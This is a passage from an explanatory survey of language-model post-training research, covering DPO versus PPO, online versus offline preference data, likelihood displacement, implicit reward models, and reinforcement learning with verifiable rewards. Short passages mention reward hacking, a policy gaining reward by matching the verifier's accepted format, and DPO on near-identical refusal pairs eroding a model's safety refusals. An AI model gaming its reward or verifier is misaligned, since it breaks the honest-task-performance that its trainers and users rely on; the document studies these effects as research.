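In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) were puzzled that DPO models often led on academic benchmarks although ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. They trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on dialogue, safety and programming. In the table, iterative DPO means repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated answers.

| Task and base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
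|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from an outside reward model (Llama 2 7B) | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers (Llama 2 7B) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness of the same models, relative to an earlier model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems (Code Llama 34B) | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems (Code Llama 34B) | 3.9% | not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
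| CodeContests, harder competition problems (Code Llama 34B) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's in 42 percent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 percent, and the rest were ties. On safety, DPO nearly matched PPO at avoiding harm but was much less helpful. It also needed more preparation. When both methods started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO reached a safety rate of only 55 percent, while PPO reached 99.5 percent. DPO did better after extra fine-tuning on safe answers, and better still after the researchers removed pairs whose two answers were both safe or both unsafe.

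The programming results are the most dramatic, but they are not evidence for learned reward models. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, and iterative DPO on APPS used pairs labeled with the same kind of tests. Neither method used a learned reward model there, so PPO's advantage on code must come from how it trains.

PPO's results also depended on careful tuning. With a small batch size and none of the usual refinements, PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6 to 18.0 percent. Three changes raised it to 44.4 percent: rescaling the estimates of how much better or worse than expected each answer was, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. Academic groups that had found PPO disappointing may have been running something like the untuned version. On dialogue,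 though, the untuned version scored 0.706, well ahead of DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model did no better on APPS with PPO than with supervised fine-tuning.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the fairer test in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, training PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO used. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average with all five preference datasets, but by only 0.7 points overall. It scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but lower by 2.5 in truthfulness.

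The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. On the best dataset PPO reached 62.2, and replacing its 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised that only to 62.8, mostly through better grade-school math. A repeat on Llama 3 8B gave 64.1 for DPO and 65.8 for PPO with the large reward model. (One sentence in the paper has DPO ahead here, but its table of results shows the reverse.)

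PPO can also train on unlabeled prompts. When Ivison and colleagues used math prompts from GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46 to 62 percent. This worked only when the reward model could score responses to the new prompts well. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the best dataset gave worse results with prompts from any other source. On Llama 3 8B, adding math and coding prompts lowered the overall average to 58.9, below the score before any preference training.

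*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer methods, training models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. Its on-policy method was a form of GRPO, which judges each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025). At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO did slightly worse than the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. At 1.5 billion, it solved 58.0 percent of the problems, against 54.4 percent for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8 percent for DPO. The study's explanation is that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from.

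The same study ran 20 variants of DPO five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. Only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, and it was worse, although at 7 billion it was the most accurate offline method. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods' scores spanned 19.3 points in math but only 0.47 points on tests of general reasoning. A ranking at one model size may not hold at another, and no policy in any of these comparisons had more than 34 billion parameters.

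### Fresh answers against collected ones

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) compared the two kinds of training using the same loss for both, IPO, the variant of DPO with a finite target. They first trained a network with 11 billion parameters to simulate human raters, then used it to relabel the pairs in four public datasets and later to evaluate the results. The offline policy trained directly on the relabeled pairs. The online policy wrote new answers throughout training, and a smaller preference model, fitted to the same pairs, selected the better one each time. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

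The online policies generally did better at equal drift from the reference model. Their best results were higher on all four datasets, clearly on two and slightly on the other two.

Tang and colleagues then saved every pair that an online run had produced and trained an offline policy on them. In the original order, this would repeat the online run. In random order, the offline policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary dataset, except on data from Chatbot Arena. Since the answers and labels were the same, the online run's advantage must have come from training on each pair when the current policy had just produced it. A little shuffling did no harm, so the match between pair and policy did not have to be exact.

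Better answers did not help either. When both answers in each pair came from the finished online policy, which was much stronger, the offline policy barely improved on its starting point. Having at least one answer from the starting model did help. A plausible reason is that changing the probability of an answer the policy would almost never write has little effect on the answers it does write. This may also be why Xu and colleagues' extra fine-tuning on safe answers worked, since it brought the model closer to its training data.

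Larger policies did not remove the problem. The gap narrowed between 770 million and 11 billion parameters, but slowly.

Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that trains only on the better answer of each pair, without lowering the probability of the other one. With that loss, an offline policy trained on the shuffled online data matched the online one. So stale data seems to do the most harm when the loss also lowers the probability of the worse answers.

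### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In all of Tang and colleagues' main runs, the preferred answers in the dataset became less likely during training, and the fall was steepest in the offline runs. Earlier researchers had also noticed this effect, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

The DPO loss can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on how much training changes the gap between the two answers' log probabilities. Suppose a preferred answer starts with a log probability of −20 and a rejected one with −18, and training moves them to −25 and −29. The gap has shifted by 6 in favor of the preferred answer, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.44. But the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred answer. The lost probability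 has to go to other answers, and the loss for this pair doesn't determine which ones.

Xu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and never writes a third, and the only pair in the data prefers the first answer to the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10 percent, the second nothing and the third 90 percent has the lowest possible DPO loss. PPO could never produce that policy, because the penalty for giving any probability to an answer the reference model never writes is infinite. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) states more generally that no theoretical guarantee connects a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward. It also credits DPO with a less noisy training signal and the ability to learn from answers written by any model.

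Razin and colleagues showed where the probability goes in the simplest setting, a single prompt with one-token answers. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Each token also has a vector, and its score is the dot product of the two, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A DPO step on the pair "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share, including the negation. Tokens whose vectors line up with what is left gain the most.

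In a made-up example with two-number vectors, the difference between the vectors for the tokens No and Never is (−1, 2). The hidden vector starts at (2, 2), and training moves it three steps in that direction, to (−1, 8). For simplicity, the tokens' own vectors stay fixed.

| Token | Vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 1) | 4 | 87% | 7 | 12% |
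| Never (rejected) | (2, −1) | 2 | 12% | −10 | about 0% |
| Yes (not in the pair) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2% | 9 | 88% |

The score for "No" rose, and its lead over "Never" grew from 2 to 17, so the loss fell. But the score for "Yes" rose even more, and the model now answers "Yes", the opposite of the answer it was trained to prefer.

The same happened in real models. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of forms of "Yes" rose. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 and the model became more likely to write "Maybe", "No" and "Never". When the two words had opposite meanings, such as "Yes" and "No", the probability mostly moved to harmless variants of the preferred word, like a lower-case "yes".

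For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts the effect:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer, and the angle brackets are a dot product. The score is high when the model's hidden vectors for the two answers are similar. In tests on subsets of a preference dataset, the preferred answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained some in those with the lowest scores. The number of characters the two answers shared barely predicted these changes.

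The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The model was already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals in more than 70 percent of the pairs. Training it to prefer one refusal to another made compliance more likely. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also raised it, but by less.

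These pairs came from the model's own answers, so on-policy data alone does not prevent displacement. IPO has the same problem. Still, DPO has improved many chatbots, and Razin and colleagues conclude that displacement is often harmless for general instruction following. It is best seen as a risk of training on pairs that are too similar, and developers can screen for those.

### Scoring answers that nobody has compared

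A reward model is useful for on-policy training only if it scores new answers accurately. DPO's implicit reward can also score new answers, so the two can be compared directly. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference pairs, then tested how often each ranked the preferred answer higher in unseen pairs.

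On new pairs from the training dataset, DPO's implicit reward and the separate reward model were about equally accurate, with the separate model more accurate in 52 percent of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90 percent of the experiments, and the implicit reward was 3 percent less accurate on average and 7 percent less at worst. The result was the same when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the answers changed because a different model had written them.

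Two benchmarks, however, seem to favor DPO. RewardBench and RM-Bench both measure how often a model gives the higher score to the answer known to be the better of two. DPO models did well on *RewardBench* (2024), except in the section made up of earlier preference datasets. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests for subtle errors and for bias toward a particular style, compared nearly 40 models and found that DPO models did better than conventional reward models.

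But these benchmarks rank models from different groups, which differ in starting model, data and size. A DPO model may do well because its starting model was good. Lin and colleagues held those things fixed, so their result is better evidence about the method. RewardBench also showed that the implicit reward is less accurate without the reference model used in training, and developers do not always document which model that was.

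A few percent of accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is a small difference, but on-policy training depends on that accuracy repeatedly, because the policy's new answers keep moving away from the original data. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the smaller preference model became less accurate as the online policy drifted, but it remained much more accurate than the policies themselves were as judges.

Tang and colleagues found that online policies wrote better answers than offline policies, even though they were worse at picking the better of two answers. On pairs from the dataset, the offline policies picked the better answer 60 to 70 percent of the time and the online policies less than half the time.

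### Why judging can be easier to learn than writing

It is not obvious why a separate reward model should help. The preference pairs contain all the information about what people want, so a reward model fitted to them cannot add any, and the answers that a policy samples later carry no new human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) turned this objection into a theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and then looked for what the theorem leaves out.

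Write $\hat r_\pi$ for the implicit reward of a policy $\pi$. Suppose that the reward network can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the policies that the language model can represent, and let $r_{\mathrm{fit}}$ be the one that best fits the pairs. If the best policy is also within the language model's reach and training finds it, then

$$\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_{\mathrm{fit}}(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;=\;\arg\max_\pi\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

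The left side is RLHF and the right side is DPO. Both methods search the same set of candidates but parameterize them differently, and the parameterization does not affect which candidate fits the data best. The result holds for any number of preference pairs, however poorly they cover the possible answers.

In practice, online training with a reward model did better than offline training when Swamy and colleagues trained small open models to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO for both to rule out differences between algorithms. The offline version trained directly on human preference pairs. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one extra layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. With the same number of training steps,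 the online version won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new human data.

Their explanation is that a simple rule for judging can imply a complicated rule for acting. To judge a route through a maze, you only need to check that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to find one you have to take the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. So a reward model can learn the simple rule from a limited set of preference pairs, and reinforcement learning then works out the complicated behavior. DPO has to learn that behavior directly from the pairs. On this account, RLHF uses computation to make up for a shortage of human data.

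Swamy and colleagues also looked at why the implicit reward is harder to learn. Unlike an ordinary reward, it sums a contribution from every token and includes a reference model. They trained an intermediate version with only the token-by-token sum. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell when they added the sum and fell again when they added the reference model. (Lin and colleagues had found no consistent difference on pairs from the training dataset, so the two studies disagree here.) Much smaller reward models picked out the best summary about as well as large ones, which suggests that judging summaries really is simple.

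If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In another test, the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge would need to know that summary, and could then simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement in that test.

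Both results fit the theory, but the second also fits a simpler explanation. The reward model was not given the human-written summary when it scored a new answer, so its scores may have been inaccurate. Most of the evidence comes from summarization, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the alternatives they tested. One alternative was that online training simply benefits from more data, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. They also predict that the gap will widen on longer tasks that need planning, such as those AI agents do, but their experiments did not cover such tasks.

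### Online and iterative DPO

The online version in that experiment is now a separate method. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, the answers are ranked, and DPO trains on a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked one, usually with the model that wrote them as the new reference. Iterative DPO does this in a few large rounds, and online DPO does it continuously. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline algorithm is in effect online if its data keep being refreshed. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online methods often do better but argues that offline ones are still worth developing.

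In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, one round of training with new answers raised the share of safe answers from 72 to 87 percent, and a second round raised it to 99.7 percent, but the model's helpfulness stayed far below PPO's.

Something has to label the new answers, though. People can do it, but slowly, and tests can do it for code. For most other tasks, developers use a reward model or a language model as judge. Xu and colleagues used a learned reward model for safety, and Swamy and colleagues used one for summaries. This brings back part B of the reward-modeling bet, a learned model that scores answers no person has seen. Training still doesn't use PPO, but DPO now relies on labels from the reward model.

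Even a single offline round often depends on a judge. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to agents that carry out long research tasks, because online reinforcement learning on such tasks is expensive. Its fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and a stronger language model scores the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives four pairs per task, or about 21,000 in all. DPO then starts from the same model that made the attempts, and this kind of offline data worked best for Tang and colleagues.

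A DPO policy can also label its own answers with its implicit reward, which avoids training a second network. Lin and colleagues tried this on a 2-billion-parameter model. After ordinary DPO, the model won 10.1 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, corrected for length. Two more rounds of training raised this to 11.1 percent with labels from the implicit reward and to 13.9 percent with labels from a separate reward model.

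## How does reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes work?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the same structure as the third step of the InstructGPT recipe, but it replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. The policy writes several answers to a question, the verifier checks each one, and an update makes the answers that passed more likely and the ones that failed less likely. People don't have to compare answers, but someone has to specify in advance what counts as correct, so the method suits mathematics and programming much better than essays or advice.

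### From a question to an update

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, describe the loop in its plainest form:

1. The software draws a question from the training set and gives it to the policy.
2. The policy samples a group of answers. Sampling is random, so the answers differ.
3. The verifier finds the final result in each answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Some developers add a small reward for following a required layout.
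4. A reinforcement learning algorithm turns these rewards into a change in the policy's parameters, and the updated policy gets the next question.

Developers did this before it had a name. Xu and colleagues' PPO runs on programming problems are one example. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning pretrained models into assistants. Its objective is that of RLHF, with a verification function $v$ in place of the reward model's score $r_\phi$:

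$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The Tülu team set $\alpha$ to 10 and trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems and half instructions with a checkable constraint. Their 8-billion-parameter model had already gone through DPO, and RLVR raised its score on GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6 percent and on the harder MATH benchmark from 42.0 to 43.7 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less, and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5 percent. Adding a learned reward model's score to the verifier's made the results worse and noisier, but a reward model was still useful for initializing PPO's critic.

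These gains were modest. Bangera and Gupta (2026) point out in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that RLVR became famous with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

### What can serve as a verifier

| Verifier | How it decides | What developers need in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Finds the final answer in the text and compares it with a reference answer | A correct answer to every question |
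| Unit tests | Runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones | Test cases for every problem and a safe place to run code |
| Instruction checks | Runs a small function for each constraint, such as a word limit or a ban on commas | A function for each type of constraint, but no reference answers |
| Proof checker | Checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic | The theorem, stated in the checker's own language, but no known proof |

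Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle are the strictest of these checkers, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. But they can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Unit tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

Answer matching can fail because models put their final answers in different places and formats, and a verifier that checks the wrong place marks a correct solution as wrong. The Tülu team looked for answers to MATH problems in three different ways, because relying on one format could lower a model's reported score by up to 10 points. A policy can therefore earn more reward just by learning to present its answers in the form the verifier accepts.

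Reference answers also limit which questions developers can use. He and colleagues point out that many puzzles, such as Sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check, and that some have several valid solutions. They paired each question with a verifier instead of an answer, and had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write both the puzzle generators and the verifiers in Python. One generator makes random grids of numbers, and the task is to find the path from corner to corner with the lowest total, which the verifier computes with a standard algorithm. After filtering, 418 programs remained, which produced 16,000 training problems.

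A 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems with answer-checking programs written by Claude went from 65.9 to 75.2 percent on a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks, and from 9.8 to 14.0 percent on a math competition, without any training data from mathematics. When He and colleagues instead used Claude's own solutions as the reference answers, with no code to check them, the relative improvement on the reasoning benchmark fell from 14 to 4 percent. Claude was evidently more reliable at writing programs to check answers than at working out the answers itself.

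### Group relative policy optimization

Either PPO or another algorithm can turn the rewards into an update. The usual choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO judges an answer against its critic's estimate of how much reward to expect, and the critic is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO has no critic. It judges an answer against the other answers to the same question, by computing an advantage for each:

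$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The advantage is how many standard deviations an answer's reward lies above or below the group's average.

With four answers to a question, the results look like this:

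| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, training pushes the two correct answers up and the two wrong ones down by the same amount. A lone success gets a bigger push up, and a lone failure gets a bigger push down. When all four rewards are equal, whether the policy got everything right or everything wrong, the advantages are zero and the question's rewards have no effect on training. Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and multiplying them all by 10 doesn't matter.

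The policy then trains to maximize

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(w_iA_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(w_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right],\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The old policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ wrote the answers, and $w_i$ is the current probability of answer $i$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so it starts at 1. Multiplying $w_i$ by the advantage rewards the policy for making good answers likelier and bad ones less likely. The clip function replaces $w_i$ with the nearest value between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the policy gains nothing by making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or a wrong answer less than 0.8 times as likely. This keeps one batch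 of answers from changing the policy too much. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The original version applies this formula to each token, using the whole answer's advantage for every token in it. A wrong step that the model later corrected is therefore reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other algorithms, because GRPO calculates each answer's advantage only by comparison with the other answers in its group. Larger groups are also less likely to contain only failures. If the policy solves a question once in 100 tries, a group of four has about a 4 percent chance of containing a correct answer, and a group of 16 has about a 15 percent chance.

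### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to see what a model could learn from verifiable rewards alone. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, without the supervised fine-tuning that comes first in the InstructGPT recipe. The researchers suspected that copying human reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

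DeepSeek's prompt only asked the model to reason and then answer, with tags around each part. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and an equally weighted one for using the tags. Software checked math answers by matching them against a reference answer, and code by running test cases. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning, partly because of the risk of reward hacking.

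Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students in which every answer is a whole number, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer among several samples raised this to 86.7 percent. The average human competitor scores far lower. DeepSeek published these scores in *Nature* in September 2025, about eight months after releasing the model. By late 2026 the strongest models had largely solved competition tests of this kind.

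The model's answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. The reward did not target these behaviors directly, but longer reasoning produced more correct answers, which were rewarded.

The benefits were uneven. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues report that R1-Zero followed checkable instructions only 46.6 percent of the time and won 24.7 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The final DeepSeek-R1 reached 83.3 and 87.6 percent after further stages, one of which used learned reward models. R1-Zero also mixed languages in its reasoning and wrote text that was hard to read, and no verifier had penalized either problem.

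### Better odds or new abilities

A rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent could mean that the model learned to solve problems it could never solve before. It could also mean that the model became reliable on problems it already solved now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success is

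$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 roughly measures which problems the model can solve at all, because a model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

RLVR can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before RLVR, solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 11 to 45 percent, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

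Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, with several families of models. The trained models were ahead when they had one try, sometimes by almost 30 points, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries $k$ grew. On one math benchmark, the base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 tries than its trained version. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Guessing does not explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the GSM8K problems that were hardest for it, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

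By contrast, distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k at every value of $k$. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR methods of the time made good solutions easier to find but did not create new ones. They left open whether much larger training runs would change this.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation unlock it.

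### Gains from meaningless rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model already knows, the reward may not need to be very informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model pretrained heavily on mathematics. Before RLVR, it solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
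|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of coin-flip rewards to the clip function in GRPO, which can amplify already common behaviors even when the rewards are noise. One such behavior in this model was reasoning in Python code without running it. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for those without, and the share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 percent during training.

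The switch to code can't be the whole explanation. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, switching entirely to code would have raised the score from 49.4 to 60.9 percent, only about half of the gain from coin-flip rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipped updates under random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the model's answers are.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this area to data contamination, the presence of test questions in pretraining text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how training on such rewards could switch on shortcuts for recalling memorized answers. It assumes that questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked, so it is better evidence of how such recall would work than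 of how common it is.

The contamination explanation fits one of Shao and colleagues' results especially well. When they tested the model on AIME 2025, which came out after the model's pretraining data ended, correct rewards were clearly ahead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

On Llama 3 and OLMo 2, meaningless rewards such as coin flips usually gave no gain or made the model worse. A large gain on a Qwen model may therefore be weak evidence that the reward was good, but the experiment does not show that verifiers are unnecessary. Many studies of RLVR in 2025 used only Qwen models.

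### The replies of 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that losses in pass@256 can hide gains from training. Developers often sample eight answers to each question. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is practically 1. Further training on that question can hardly raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the policy gives. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model from epoch 5 to epoch 20, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

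Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it could no longer solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on questions with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. Standard GRPO would have learned nothing from those questions, but Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without normalizing within the group, so the policy could still learn what to avoid.

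This is the best evidence that plain RLVR can expand the set of problems a model can solve, but it is hard to establish that a problem was unsolvable before training. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time, so some of the newly solvable problems may have been solvable all along.

Losing the ability to solve some questions matters in practice because many systems sample several answers and select one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a method designed to keep the model able to solve questions that the base model solves only rarely, and finds that most of the method's advantage comes from preserving this ability. The evidence covers one family of models and two math benchmarks.

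*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the row of zeros in the table above, where every sampled answer fails and the question provides no signal for GRPO. Those are the questions that would extend what a model can solve. The method first samples up to 256 answers per question to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. It then fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of those problems, runs GRPO and repeats the cycle twice. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, and the models solved 226 of the 538 problems they could not solve before.

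Ordinary RLVR lowered the average by 0.5 points, but individual results varied widely. It raised one model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 percent and lowered another's on MATH from 73.6 to 55.4 percent. Every cycle of the new method includes a teacher's solutions, so its gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The gain is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve.

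The distinction between better odds and new abilities may be less sharp than it looks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a long solution succeeds only if every step does, so its probability shrinks exponentially with length. If a model gets each step of a 40-step solution right 80 percent of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 7,500 tries, and pass@256 is about 3 percent. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95 percent, the solution succeeds about 13 percent of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost always failed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

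Bangera and Gupta found something similar on a small scale when they followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Its first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They read this as sharpening, since the base model could already solve almost all the problems, but Yue and colleagues usually saw pass@256 fall. Bangera and Gupta also trained simple probes to detect reasoning errors from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at every stage.

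Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether RLVR adds new abilities depends on what the base model can do. If the model's samples include complete solutions, RLVR makes them more frequent. If the model has every skill a problem needs but never combines them, RLVR may have nothing to reinforce. If the skills are missing, the model needs other training first. In tests on artificial tasks with three small models, some models that could reliably carry out each operation still failed to learn the combination. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations fixed this, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

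Two surveys, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), likewise conclude that the effect depends on the base model and the task. The second adds that it also depends on the length of training, since long runs can begin to favor rare but successful solutions. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) instead attributes the conflicting findings to primacy bias, the tendency of a learning system to rely too heavily on its earliest experience.

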